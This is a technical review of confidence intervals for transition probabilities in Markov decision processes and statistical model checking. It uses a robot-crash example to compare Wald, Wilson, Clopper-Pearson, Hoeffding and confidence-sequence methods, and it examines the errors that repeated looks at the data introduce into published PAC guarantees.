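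For long-run average reward, Ortner gives a bound that uses the diameter, which is the longest expected time to get from one state to another by the quickest route. With known rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most the diameter times the largest L1 error of any state-action pair. The bound requires, among other conditions, that both the true and the estimated model allow travel between any two states. This excludes a model in which a robot can never leave the crash state, because its diameter is infinite.

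### Testing a model against the log

The limit theorem also gives a test of whether a log agrees with a given set of transition probabilities, such as those of the simulator in which a controller was trained. For each state-action pair, the analyst squares the difference between the observed and expected counts of each possible next state, divides it by the expected count, and sums the results. Su and colleagues prove that this sum approaches a chi-square distribution if the model is correct, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of possible next states minus one. The sums for different pairs are independent in the limit, so the analyst can add them to test the whole model.

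Suppose the simulator gives the robot probabilities of 0.95 for advancing, 0.04 for staying put and 0.01 for crashing. The expected counts in 200 visits are 190, 8 and 2, but the observed counts were 180, 18 and 2. The chi-square statistic is 13.0, above the 5% threshold of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom, so the test rejects the simulator. A simulator with probabilities of 0.905, 0.09 and 0.005 would pass, with a statistic of about 1.0, even though its crash probability is half the observed share. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence about rare crashes. The chi-square approximation is also unreliable when an expected count is only 1 or 2.

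### Actions that the operator stops choosing

These results depend on visit counts that keep growing. Suppose a cautious operator drives fast through cell 3 at step i with probability 1/(i + 1)². These probabilities sum to about 1.64, so on average the log contains fewer than two fast drives, however long it runs. Su and colleagues prove that when such a sum is finite, there are MDPs for which no estimator has a limit theorem under any scaling.

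Their proof takes a number N that the visit count is very unlikely ever to exceed, and gives the state-action pair 2(N + 1) possible next states, arranged in groups of two. Each group has a total probability of 1/(N + 1), split in one of two ways: either one state has all of it, or the other state has a small part, 2ε. With probability at least 1/3, a given group never appears in the data. Any estimator then has to guess between the two splits, and a wrong guess means an error of at least ε. In the worst case, at least half of these guesses are wrong, so the probability of such an error never falls below 1/6.

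Consistency fails for the same reason, since it requires this probability to tend to zero.

If the operator drives fast with probability 1/(i + 1) instead, the sum grows without limit. The count-based estimate is then consistent as long as the robot keeps returning to cell 3 at regular intervals. But even if the robot were in cell 3 at every step, a million steps would contain only about 14 fast drives on average. Su and colleagues leave open the cases between their two results, including counts that grow this slowly. Such counts matter for safety because a careful operator avoids risky actions, and the customer most needs to know the crash probabilities of those actions.

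### Intervals that start from a prior

A Bayesian analyst begins with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which transition probabilities the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. The prior for the outcomes of a state-action pair is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter per outcome. The analyst updates it by adding each observed count to the matching parameter. A 95% credible interval contains the transition probability with probability 0.95 under the updated distribution.

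A credible interval describes one robot given its data. A customer may well prefer it to a coverage guarantee, because a prior can express how common safe robots are. The interval's coverage is correct on average over robots drawn from the prior, but may be poor for a particular robot.

The choice of prior can change the interval substantially. With all three prior parameters equal to 1, two crashes in 200 visits give a 95% credible interval of about 0.003 to 0.035. With all three equal to 10, the interval is about 0.027 to 0.084, which excludes the observed share of 0.01, because the prior counts as 30 earlier visits divided equally among the outcomes. As visits accumulate, the credible interval for a true probability strictly between 0 and 1 approaches the Wald interval, and its coverage approaches 95%. For an action that the operator never chose, the interval depends only on the prior.

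### Linearly updating intervals

Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, use a related method that starts with a range of priors. It assumes the grey-box setting. Each transition has an interval from L to U, and a lower and an upper strength that say how many visits the prior information is worth. After N visits, k of which led to the outcome, the new limits are:

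L′ = (nL + k)/(n + N) and U′ = (nU + k)/(n + N)

For the lower limits, n is the upper strength if every outcome's observed share is at or above its old lower limit, and the lower strength otherwise. The rule for the upper limits mirrors this. Data that conflict with the old intervals therefore have more influence and can widen an interval. After each update, both strengths increase by N.

In their experiments, Suilen and colleagues started with intervals from 0.0001 to 0.9999 and strengths of 5 and 10. With these settings, the robot's 200 visits give an interval of about 0.0095 to 0.057 for the crash probability. Hoeffding's inequality, with an error rate of 0.01 divided equally among the corridor's 60 transitions, gives an interval of 0 to 0.163.

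They compared the two kinds of interval on six test problems, repeating each experiment 100 times. For each set of intervals, they computed the controller that performs best under the least favourable probabilities in those intervals. On every problem, linearly updating intervals were the first to lead to an optimal controller, though PAC intervals did about equally well on two. One of these was a chain of 30 states, in which each action either moves the system forward or sends it back to the start. Both methods chose wrong actions after about five runs and recovered within about 100. Intervals based on UCRL2 needed more than 100,000 runs. All the interval methods usually predicted performance no better than the controller's true performance.

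The comparison with PAC intervals is hard to interpret because the paper's formula divides the half-width by the number of transitions, when it should divide the error rate by that number. For the corridor, this gives a half-width of 0.0019 instead of 0.153. The paper also centres the intervals on an estimate that adds nine to every count, which would put the robot's crash interval at about 0.047 to 0.050. If the software follows the printed formula, the intervals it produces have no PAC guarantee.

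Linearly updating intervals have no such guarantee either, and their coverage can get worse with more data. Each limit is the average of an updated prior, so the interval's width reflects the choice of prior but not the random error in the counts. The width shrinks roughly as 1/N, while the error of the estimate shrinks only as 1/√N. With the same starting values, a single update on 10,000 visits gives an interval about 0.001 wide, which contains a true probability of 1/2 about 7% of the time. For a true crash probability of 0.01, the upper limit is never below the true value after 200 visits, but it is below it about 38% of the time after 100,000. The limits still converge to the true probability, as Suilen and colleagues state.

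The method has a clearer advantage when the transition probabilities change. Hoeffding's inequality and the limit theorem both assume that the probabilities stay fixed, and a count-based estimate keeps averaging old and new data. Suilen and colleagues handle change by capping the strengths. If the cap is 100, a batch of 100 new visits counts as much as all the earlier data combined. A lower cap makes the intervals adapt faster but slows their convergence when the probabilities are fixed.

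Suilen and colleagues tested this on the chain by swapping the transition probabilities of its actions after 100 to 100,000 runs, which made the opposite action the best one. The exploring controller followed its preferred action only 80% of the time, to keep the other actions in the data. Of the three methods tested (linearly updating intervals, UCRL2 intervals and prior-based point estimates), only linearly updating intervals led to optimal controllers both before and after the swap. They left out PAC intervals because the PAC guarantee is meaningless once the distribution changes.

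## Do large-sample intervals keep their stated error rate at small visit counts?

Suppose the analyst decides in advance to have the robot drive fast through cell 3 exactly 1,000 times, and it never crashes. The count-based estimate of the crash probability is 0. The Wald interval's width is computed from the observed share of crashes, so it is also 0. The 95% interval therefore contains only 0, which, taken literally, means there is no risk of a crash.

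A robot with crash probability p completes 1,000 visits without a crash with probability (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% at p = 0.00299. Any larger p would make a crash-free record less than 5% likely, so the exact one-sided 95% upper limit is about 0.003, or roughly three divided by the number of visits. The two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval allows a 2.5% error rate at each end, so its upper limit is slightly higher, at 0.0037.

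If the true crash probability is 0.001, 36.8% of all data sets of this size contain no crash. The Wald interval then has zero width and misses the true value, so its error rate is at least 36.8% instead of 5%. Raising the confidence level or dividing δ among the transitions doesn't help, because either change only multiplies the zero width by a larger number. If all ten cells of the corridor have this crash probability and the analyst samples each 1,000 times, at least one of the ten Wald intervals misses in 99% of data sets.

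Suppose a customer accepts crash probabilities of up to 0.0005 per step. A robot whose crash probability is twice that limit passes a test based on the Wald interval 36.8% of the time. With the one-sided exact limit, a robot needs at least 5,990 visits to pass, even if it never crashes, and this robot would complete that many without a crash only 0.25% of the time.

### When a sample is large enough

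The Wald interval's coverage approaches 95% as visits accumulate, but not steadily. For a true crash probability of 0.001, its coverage is 63% at 1,000 visits, 94% at 2,900, 80% at 3,000 and 93% at 10,000. The drop between 2,900 and 3,000 visits comes from data sets with a single crash. One crash gives an upper limit of 0.00102 at 2,900 visits, just above the true value, but 0.00099 at 3,000 visits, just below it. The interval therefore misses the true value at 3,000 visits in the roughly 15% of data sets that contain exactly one crash.

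The quality of the approximation depends mainly on the expected number of crashes, which is the visit count multiplied by p. An analyst therefore needs a rough value of p to judge whether 1,000 visits are enough, but p is the quantity the visits are meant to estimate. For any visit count, some nonzero crash probabilities are so small that the robot will almost certainly not crash during the test, and for these the Wald interval's coverage is close to zero. This is consistent with the limit theorem, which applies to a fixed p as the number of visits grows.

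### Coverage on average and coverage for every probability

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, call a method sound if its coverage is at least the stated level for every true probability p. Some popular intervals reach this level only on average, with all values of p between 0 and 1 weighted equally.

Such an average barely reflects how an interval performs for rare events. Crash probabilities below 0.003 make up 0.3% of the range from 0 to 1, so an interval that failed every time for all of them would lose at most 0.3 percentage points of average coverage, and slightly higher coverage elsewhere could make up for the loss. But the customer's robot is likely to have a crash probability in this part of the range. The average gives equal weight to all crash probabilities, including 0.5, although nobody would seek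 certification for a robot that crashes on half of its steps.

Average coverage could be the right measure if the weights came from a prior based on evidence about the robots customers test, but equal weights are a poor substitute for such a prior. Even with equal weights, the Wald interval's average coverage can fall far below its stated level. With two visits, the interval contains the true probability only if exactly one visit ends in a crash, so its average coverage is one third.

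### Fifty visits at 90% confidence

An interval's coverage can be calculated without simulation. For a given p and 50 visits, the number of crashes can be anything from 0 to 50. Budde and colleagues calculate the binomial probability of each count and the interval it would produce. The coverage is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain p.

Suppose a state-action pair is visited 50 times and the true crash probability is 0.01. No crashes occur 60.5% of the time, and the 90% Wald interval is then the single point 0, which excludes the true value. With four or more crashes, the interval's lower limit is above 0.01. The interval contains 0.01 only when there are one, two or three crashes, so its coverage is 39.3%.

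Budde and colleagues plot the results for all values of p. The Wald interval falls below 90% for many of them, and Wilson's interval without a continuity correction falls below 90% for some. The Clopper-Pearson interval never does. Okamoto's bound, which is Hoeffding's inequality applied to counts, has coverage above 98% throughout, so it is much wider than it needs to be. The same calculation at three values of p gives:

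| 90% interval, 50 visits | p = 0.004 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 18.1% | 39.3% | 88.1% |
| Wilson, no correction | 81.8% | 91.1% | 88.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 98.3% | 98.6% | 93.5% |
| Okamoto | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98.5% |

When p = 0.5, the approximate intervals' coverage is only about two percentage points below the stated level. The large shortfalls occur when p is small, because the count is then usually 0 or 1 and a normal curve describes it poorly.

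### Wilson, Agresti-Coull and related intervals

Wilson's interval also uses the normal approximation, but with the variance calculated from each candidate value of p instead of from the observed share. It contains every p for which the observed share lies within the allowed number of standard deviations of p. The interval therefore has a positive width even when no crashes are observed. After 1,000 visits without a crash, its 95% upper limit is 0.0038.

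The interval can fail when a data set contains a single crash. At 50 visits and 90% confidence, one crash gives a lower limit of about 0.0045. If the true probability is 0.004, the interval misses it whenever the robot crashes at least once, which happens in 18.2% of data sets. With more visits, the problem persists but occurs at smaller probabilities. With 1,000 visits and a true probability of 0.00017, the 95% interval covers the true value only 84% of the time.

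These misses overstate the crash probability, so they don't lead a customer to accept a dangerous robot. With zero, one or two crashes in 1,000 visits, Wilson's upper limit is slightly higher than Clopper-Pearson's. The same error would be dangerous if the rare outcome were a good one, such as a stuck robot freeing itself, because a safety argument would then rely on the lower limit.

Alan Agresti and Brent Coull proposed a simpler interval in 1998. At 95% confidence, it applies the Wald formula after adding about two crashes and two visits without a crash to the data. It has the same centre as Wilson's interval but is wider. The extra width largely corrects the low coverage at small probabilities, though coverage can still fall short elsewhere. For p = 0.5 and 50 visits, the 95% Wald, Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals all have 93.5% coverage. Budde and colleagues also classify as unsound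 the arcsine and logit intervals, which apply the normal approximation to a transformed probability.

### The dispute over Wilson's interval with a continuity correction

The continuity correction allows for counts being whole numbers by widening Wilson's interval. It calculates the lower limit as if the observed count were half a crash lower, and the upper limit as if it were half a crash higher. In their 2024 preprint, Meggendorfer and colleagues state as a theorem that the corrected interval has at least the stated coverage for every p, as Hoeffding's and Clopper-Pearson's intervals do. Their appendix proves results about the interval's width and the number of samples it needs, but they give no proof of its coverage.

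Budde and colleagues classify the corrected interval as unsound. They note that Robert Newcombe had already observed coverage slightly below the stated level in 1998, and they report shortfalls at high confidence levels when p is close to 0 or 1. This is more a change of view than a dispute between two groups, because all three researchers who wrote the preprint also co-wrote the later paper. Budde and colleagues cite the preprint as confirming the shortfall. Meggendorfer and colleagues revised the preprint in April 2025. In the abstract of the version published that October, they write that some methods in use "even compromise the correctness guarantees", but they do not name those methods.

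The coverage calculation shows that Budde and colleagues are right. With 1,000 visits and one crash, the corrected 95% interval has a lower limit of 0.0000522. If the true crash probability is 0.000052, the interval misses it whenever there is a crash, which happens in 5.07% of data sets, slightly more than the permitted 5%.

The excess is larger at higher confidence levels. At 99%, a true probability of 0.00003 gives an error rate of 3.0% instead of 1%. If the analyst divides a δ of 0.05 among the corridor's 60 transitions, each interval is allowed an error rate of 0.083%, but for a true probability of 0.00002 the actual rate is about 2%, 24 times as high. The correction is therefore least reliable when δ is divided among many transitions. At 90% confidence and 50 visits, by contrast, Budde and colleagues found no shortfall, and the corrected interval was almost the same as Clopper-Pearson's.

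The corrected interval also has little benefit to offset its risk. Budde and colleagues calculate that a half-width of 0.05 at 90% confidence requires 288 visits in the worst case with the corrected interval and 290 with Clopper-Pearson. In Meggendorfer and colleagues' comparison on benchmark models, the corrected interval reduced the number of samples needed by an average factor of 1.29 relative to Hoeffding's inequality, and Clopper-Pearson reduced it by 1.28. They used the corrected interval when they combined all their model-based improvements, but these figures suggest that Clopper-Pearson would have saved nearly as many samples.

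### The intervals that model checkers use

Statistical model checkers usually estimate the crash probability of a whole run. Each simulated run either reaches the crash state or doesn't, so the statistical problem is the same as for a single transition, with runs in place of visits. Budde and colleagues reviewed the default methods of current tools, using the papers that describe them and, for some, the software or its documentation. Eight tools could estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs:

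| Tools | Default interval | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| COSMOS, UPPAAL SMC | Clopper-Pearson | Yes |
| C-SMC, PLASMA Lab, earlier MODES | Okamoto | Yes, but wide |
| FIG | Wilson, no correction | No |
| PRISM | Student's t | No |
| SBIP | Normal (Wald) | No |

Student's t interval widens the Wald interval slightly to allow for the estimated variance. It doesn't solve the problem of rare events, because its width is still zero when every run has the same result.

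The review covers default settings, so it doesn't show that users of the three unsound tools obtained wrong results. Errors are likely to be small if the probability is moderate and the number of runs is large. Users who estimate the probability of rare failures have more reason to check the default. Sound defaults are less common when the user specifies a precision and the tool chooses the number of runs, with only two of ten tools having one.

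Budde and colleagues implemented their recommendations in the tool MODES, whose default interval for probabilities has since changed. Version 3.1.273, which they used in their experiments, applied Wilson's interval with the continuity correction, and version 3.1.281 uses the Clopper-Pearson interval.

### Whether exact intervals are too wide

Agresti and Coull (1998) argued that approximate intervals are better than exact ones. They objected that an exact 95% interval has coverage above 95% for most values of p, which makes it wider than the stated level requires. They preferred intervals whose coverage stays close to 95%, sometimes a little above and sometimes a little below.

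This describes moderate probabilities well. For p = 0.5 and 50 visits, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval has 96.7% coverage, compared with 93.5% for the three approximate intervals. If half of the 50 visits end in a crash, the Clopper-Pearson interval is about 8% wider than Wilson's. The extra width shrinks as the sample grows. To reach a worst-case half-width of 0.01, Clopper-Pearson needs only about 1% more visits than the normal approximation.

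For rare crashes, the comparison is different:

| 95% interval, 1,000 visits | Upper limit after no crashes | Coverage at p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0 | 63.2% |
| Wilson, no correction | 0.0038 | 92.0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.0037 | 98.1% |
| Agresti-Coull | 0.0046 | 98.1% |
| Wilson, with correction | 0.0048 | 98.1% |
| Hoeffding | 0.043 | over 99.9% |

Clopper-Pearson has the lowest upper limit in the table, apart from the Wald interval, whose upper limit is useless here. Agresti and Coull's own interval is wider and has the same coverage. The complaint about wasted width applies to Hoeffding's inequality, whose upper limit is more than ten times as high as Clopper-Pearson's.

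An analyst can also get tighter limits without giving up the guarantee. If only the upper limit matters, using a one-sided exact limit lowers it from 0.0037 to 0.0030. Budde and colleagues mention two other sound methods, one by Blyth, Still and Casella and one by Wang, that give the shortest intervals in a specific sense. They don't recommend either for routine use because both are hard to implement and slow to compute.

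Tests on complete models give the approximations some support. Budde and colleagues took 44 benchmark problems that ask for an expected reward. For each problem, they calculated a 95% normal interval, the general form of the Wald interval, from 1,000 runs, and repeated this 5,000 times. The average coverage was 94.6% and the lowest was 90.8%. Coverage was below 95% on 31 problems, but the shortfall was statistically significant on only ten, and for most of the models it would make little practical difference to a user.

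They also built a small chain in which a rare path carries a large reward. With 500 runs, the normal interval's coverage was about 39%, roughly the probability of seeing a one-in-a-thousand event at least once in 500 runs. The interval failed mainly because most data sets didn't contain the event.

Agresti and Coull's argument therefore holds when the probabilities are moderate and an occasional extra error does little harm. An analyst might use Wilson's interval to compare two simulators, to decide which cell to sample next, or to report how often the robot stays put. In a long list of such estimates, it matters little if 6% of the intervals miss instead of 5%. A miss matters more when bounding the probability of a rare crash, because the customer relies on that particular interval and may accept a dangerous robot if it is wrong. Approximate intervals are also poorly suited to an interval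 MDP, since its guarantee requires every interval to be correct at once.

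## Repeated looks at the data and the price of a valid guarantee

The Clopper-Pearson interval has at least its stated coverage at any visit count the analyst fixes in advance. Many analysts instead collect some data, look at the interval and collect more if it isn't good enough. This raises the error rate, even though each interval would be valid on its own.

Suppose the customer wants a crash probability below 0.01 per step and accepts a robot once the one-sided exact 95% upper confidence limit is below 0.01. A robot passes after 299 visits with no crashes, 473 with one, 628 with two or 773 with three. A robot whose crash probability is exactly 0.01 passes at most 5% of the time if the analyst plans a single test at one of these counts, but 10.7% of the time if the analyst tests at all four and stops at the first pass. With unlimited tests, it is certain to pass eventually.

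Stopping when the interval is narrow enough has a similar effect. Budde and colleagues point out that the width of the interval is correlated with the observed share of crashes. An analyst who plans for the worst case needs 290 visits to get a Clopper-Pearson interval with a half-width of 0.05 at 90% confidence. If the robot hasn't crashed, the interval is already this narrow after 29 visits. An analyst who checks after every visit therefore stops early when there have been unusually few crashes, even if that was by chance. In Budde and colleagues' plots, the coverage of this procedure falls below 90% for some crash probabilities.

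The same goes for checking a Wald interval after every visit and stopping once it is narrow enough. Yuan Shih Chow and Herbert Robbins proved that the interval's coverage approaches the stated level as the requested half-width shrinks to zero, but their result doesn't guarantee that coverage at any particular half-width.

An analyst can keep the guarantee by using part of δ for a rough first interval, then using the rest to calculate how many more visits are needed at the least favourable probability in that interval. Frey's method instead uses a stricter confidence level at every look, chosen to give the intended overall coverage. Calculating that stricter level becomes very hard for sample sizes of around 100 to 1,000.

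### Visit counts that depend on chance

An analyst who starts every run of an MDP from the initial state can't fix the visit counts in advance, even if they never look at the intervals. During one run, the robot drives fast from cell 3 until it advances or crashes. If this takes N attempts, it stayed put N − 1 times, and the estimated probability of staying put is (N − 1)/N. This estimate averages 0.046 over many data sets of one run each, although the true probability is 0.09. The bias shrinks with more runs, but N is still random, and the coverage proof for Clopper-Pearson assumes it is fixed. Many algorithms also favour actions that look promising, which makes the counts depend on earlier results.

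One remedy is to use only the first m visits to each state-action pair, as R-MAX does. The interval is valid because the analyst chose m in advance, but this method ignores the data from later visits and gives no useful interval for a pair with fewer than m visits.

A confidence sequence is a stream of intervals, one for each visit count, that are all correct simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves that for the final interval to have the stated coverage under every stopping rule that depends only on past data, the whole stream must be a confidence sequence. One such rule is to stop at the first interval that misses the true value. The analyst doesn't know the true value and couldn't apply this rule, but it is still a valid stopping rule mathematically.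 If the stream contained a wrong interval with probability above δ, this rule would end on a wrong interval equally often, and the final interval would not have the stated coverage.

### The law of the iterated logarithm

Intervals designed for a fixed sample size can't form a confidence sequence. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that, for a transition with probability p, the error of the count-based estimate comes close to √(2p(1 − p)·ln ln N/N) infinitely often as the number of observations N grows. The half-width of an ordinary 95% interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Because ln ln N grows without limit, the error exceeds the half-width infinitely often, with probability one.

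Kueffner and colleagues apply this to an MDP with two steps. The only action in the start state leads to a middle state with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. The only action in the middle state always leads to the goal, so the probability of reaching the goal is p. If an algorithm keeps recalculating a fixed-sample interval for p, the interval will exclude p at some point, and a stopping rule that depends on the data could stop there.

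This is a gap in the proof of correctness, but it doesn't show that a particular algorithm gives wrong answers. The width of Hoeffding's interval depends only on N, unless the interval reaches 0 or 1. An algorithm that stops once this one interval is narrow enough therefore stops at a count known in advance, so its guarantee still holds.

An example in the appendix gets around this by using both transitions, though the printed notation mixes them up. The sampler tries the second transition so rarely that its interval still runs from 0 to 1. The interval for the value then runs from 0 to the upper limit for p. If the required width happens to equal p, the algorithm stops when this upper limit falls below p, which is exactly when the interval is wrong. By the law of the iterated logarithm, this happens with probability one. The example is contrived, since nobody would deliberately set the required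 width to the unknown p.

The law also takes effect extremely slowly. For p = 1/2, the typical largest error overtakes Hoeffding's half-width only when ln N exceeds 2/δ, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ visits for δ = 0.05. The error rate can exceed δ much earlier, but Hoeffding's interval is very conservative. At one large visit count, the 95% interval misses a probability of 1/2 only about 0.7% of the time, so the total error stays below 5% even after seven looks. The interval is far more conservative for a crash probability of 0.01. Clopper-Pearson is only slightly conservative at large counts, and the four tests above were enough to double its error rate.

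### The objection to published PAC proofs

Algorithms for statistical model checking of MDPs usually repeat three steps. They sample the MDP, calculate an interval for each transition, and solve the resulting interval MDP for bounds on the value. If the bounds are too far apart, they collect more data. Kueffner and colleagues claim that six published works use the whole error allowance δ again at each repetition, which invalidates their proofs:

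- Weininger and colleagues (2021), *Guaranteed Trade-Offs in Dynamic Information Flow Tracking Games*
- Agarwal and colleagues (2022), *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP*
- Suilen and colleagues, *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*
- Baier and colleagues (2023), *Strategy Synthesis in Markov Decision Processes under Limited Sampling Access*
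- Badings and colleagues (2023), *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*
- Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2024), *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*

On this account, the proofs rely on the assumption that only the last interval matters, so that the probability of an error at termination equals that at a fixed sample size. This is false in general, because the decision to stop depends on the same data as the interval.

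The mathematical point is sound, and two of the four critics co-wrote papers on the list, Maximilian Weininger the first and Patrick Wienhöft the fourth. No published reply or correction seems to have appeared by October 2026, but the criticism dates only from June, so the lack of a reply doesn't settle whether it is fair to each of the six papers. The criticism can apply only to the variant of *Robust Anytime Learning* with PAC intervals, since linearly updating intervals never had a PAC guarantee.

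The practical damage may be small. Kueffner and colleagues found no case in which an implementation based on Hoeffding's inequality reliably fails, which is consistent with the inequality being conservative. This argument is weaker for Badings and colleagues, who instead use an interval that Meggendorfer and colleagues show is a somewhat wider version of Clopper-Pearson. It would also fail for anyone who switched to a tighter interval to save samples but kept the old stopping rule.

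Suilen and colleagues report in their survey of robust MDPs that PAC methods in statistical model checking are said to give "anytime or best-effort" guarantees. For properties without a time limit, these methods aren't guaranteed to finish within a polynomial number of samples. Users therefore depend on bounds that hold whenever they stop, and reusing δ for each look at the data undermines those bounds.

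### Dividing δ among the looks

The simplest repair applies the union bound to the looks. The analyst fixes a grid of visit counts n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on, and gives look i an error allowance δᵢ, with all the allowances adding up to at most δ. The probability that any of the intervals is wrong is then at most δ, however the analyst decides to stop. With Hoeffding's inequality, the half-width at look i is

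√(ln(2/δᵢ)/(2nᵢ))

Kueffner and colleagues work out how the choice of grid and allowances affects this width. The table applies their result to Hoeffding's interval after 102,400 visits, with a total δ of 0.05. This is the tenth look on the doubling grid, which has looks at 200, 400, 800 visits and so on, and the 512th on the even grid, which has a look every 200 visits.

| Grid | δᵢ/δ | Growth of ln(2/δᵢ) | Half-width |
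|---|---|---|---|
| One planned look | 1 | none | 0.0042 |
| Doubling | 6/(π²i²) | like ln ln N | 0.0066 |
| Doubling | 1/2ⁱ | like ln N | 0.0072 |
| Every 200 visits | 6/(π²i²) | like ln N | 0.0090 |
| Every 200 visits | 1/2ⁱ | like N | 0.0418 |

Halving the allowance at each evenly spaced look is a serious mistake, because the half-width in the last row never falls below 0.0416, however much data the analyst collects. The best combination needs about 2.4 times as many visits as a single planned look to reach the same precision. A disadvantage of the doubling grid is that an interval that just misses the target at one look can't improve until the visit count has doubled.

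Ashok and colleagues divided δ among the looks, halving it each time. Kueffner and colleagues accept their proof but report that the original software had a bug and did not divide δ properly.

### A running test of each candidate probability

The union bound treats each look as a separate experiment, although successive looks share most of their data. A confidence sequence can use this overlap. The analyst tests every candidate value q for the crash probability, starting each candidate with a score of 1. Before each visit, the analyst forecasts a crash with probability u, based only on earlier visits. After the visit, the analyst multiplies each candidate's score by u/q if the robot crashed and by (1 − u)/(1 − q) if it did not.

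If q is the true crash probability, the factor averages q·(u/q) + (1 − q)·(1 − u)/(1 − q) = 1, whatever the forecast. A non-negative score that starts at 1 and on average neither rises nor falls is a test martingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. To see why, suppose the analyst stops as soon as the score reaches 1/δ, or at some final visit if it hasn't. The average score on stopping is still 1. If more than a fraction δ of data sets reached 1/δ, they alone would bring the average above 1.

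The analyst rejects each candidate whose score exceeds 1/δ, and the remaining candidates form the interval. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability stays in the interval at every visit. If the forecasts approach the true probability and always assign positive probability to every possible outcome, the score of every false candidate grows exponentially and the interval shrinks to the true probability.

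The score is a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the forecasts and the candidate q predicted the data. Kueffner and colleagues propose using the share of crashes so far as the forecast. As printed, their formula gives a forecast of 0 until the robot first crashes. That crash then reduces every candidate's score to 0 permanently, so the test can't reject any candidate afterwards. Their software performs well with this method, so it presumably avoids forecasts of exactly 0 or 1.

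Another of their forecasts starts from a uniform prior, which means adding one crash and one crash-free visit to the counts. The product of all the factors then simplifies. After k crashes in N visits, the interval contains every q for which

P(exactly k crashes in N visits, if the probability is q) ≥ δ/(N + 1)

For the robot's two crashes in 200 visits, the running test gives a 95% interval from about 0.0001 to 0.062, which is valid at every visit count. Clopper-Pearson gave 0.001 to 0.036 and Hoeffding's inequality gave 0 to 0.106, each for a single planned look. The running test's interval is still much narrower than Hoeffding's.

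### Testing the value directly

To find the risk of driving fast in cell 3, an algorithm needs the average risk over the possible next states. Methods based on separate intervals divide δ among the outcomes and then combine the intervals in the least favourable way. The value test of Kueffner and colleagues replaces the candidate probability q with a candidate distribution Q over all the outcomes. After each visit, the test multiplies the score of Q by the ratio of the observed outcome's forecast probability to its probability under Q. This single test uses the whole allowance for the pair.

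The lower bound on the average value is the lowest average under any distribution that the test has not rejected. Searching all of these would be slow with many outcomes. Kueffner and colleagues prove that, if every outcome has occurred, the minimising distribution gives outcome r a probability proportional to

(count of r)/(η + value of r)

for a single number η. A large η leaves the distribution close to the observed shares, while a smaller one shifts probability towards outcomes with low values. The algorithm adjusts η by repeated bisection until the score equals 1/δ. The upper bound works the same way with the signs of the values reversed.

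The new algorithm divides δ among the state-action pairs and runs a separate confidence sequence for each. It can therefore update its bounds after every visit and choose where to sample next without waiting for a planned look at the whole model.

### What the experiments measured

Kueffner and colleagues first compared the methods on single distributions with between 2 and 50 outcomes, using 100,000 samples and 90% confidence. They included a Clopper-Pearson interval that uses all of δ at one moment, to measure how much repeated looks reduce precision. The value test was always among the most precise methods and sometimes more precise than this interval, because it doesn't estimate the probabilities separately.

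They then ran 20 methods on benchmark MDPs with between 62 and about 345,000 states and counted the samples needed to reach a set precision. They averaged each result over ten runs and stopped any run after 120 seconds. For each MDP, they divided a method's sample count by that of the best method. The method's score is the geometric mean of these ratios over all the MDPs. Sample counts below 100 are treated as equal, and a timeout is treated as twice the worst result.

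| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Value test | 1.3 |
| Likelihood-ratio test with uniform prior | 1.5 |
| New algorithm with Clopper-Pearson on a doubling grid | 1.6 |
| Three-step algorithm with Clopper-Pearson, δᵢ ∝ 1/i² | 5.9 |
| Three-step algorithm with Hoeffding, δᵢ ∝ 1/i² | 6.8 |
| Three-step algorithm with Hoeffding, δᵢ ∝ 1/2ⁱ | 22 |
| Corrected version of Ashok and colleagues' algorithm | 50 |

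According to the abstract, the new implementation needs 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art. This figure compares the best method on each model with the baseline in the last row, a corrected reimplementation of the 2019 algorithm. The value test alone needs about 38 times fewer samples than that baseline, and about 4.5 times fewer than the best of the three-step algorithms that divide δ using the union bound.

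Martingales contribute little even to this factor of 4.5. The third row of the table uses the new algorithm but keeps the union bound over looks, and its score is only about a fifth worse than the value test's. Most of the gain over the three-step method therefore comes from updating the bounds continuously and using them to direct the sampling. Changing both the schedule of looks and the allowances, the latter from 1/2ⁱ to 1/i², reduced the sample count by a factor of about three.

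Results varied widely around these averages. On a model of a network protocol with few random outcomes, the value test needed about 21,000 samples and the best three-step method about 27,000. On a model whose actions have about three possible outcomes each, they needed about 317,000 and 3.8 million. The value test also timed out on one model. Some of the precision targets were very loose, at 0.7 and 0.9 for two of the benchmarks, which hardly restricts a probability. The results are therefore less informative about the high precision that a safety certificate for rare crashes would need.

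### Savings from the structure of the model

Meggendorfer and colleagues reduce the amount of data in another way, by not allocating any of δ to probabilities that don't matter. For each of nine benchmark problems, they collected a fixed data set and calculated bounds on the value with Hoeffding's inequality and an equal division of δ. They then looked for the smallest part of the data that gave equally precise bounds with their improvements. The amount of data needed fell by a factor of 2 to 134. In the best case, 455 samples gave bounds as precise as those from 61,140 samples without the improvements. The comparison measures only precision. An analyst who stopped as soon as a growing data set was precise enough would also need wider bounds to account for the repeated looks.

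Their better intervals account for only a small part of this, a factor of about 1.3. Two of their techniques show how a model's structure helps.

If a state-action pair has only two possible successors, a single interval covers both probabilities. This doesn't extend to three successors, because the error in the third probability could be as large as the other two errors combined. On average, using a single interval for pairs with two successors reduced the number of samples by a factor of only 1.05.

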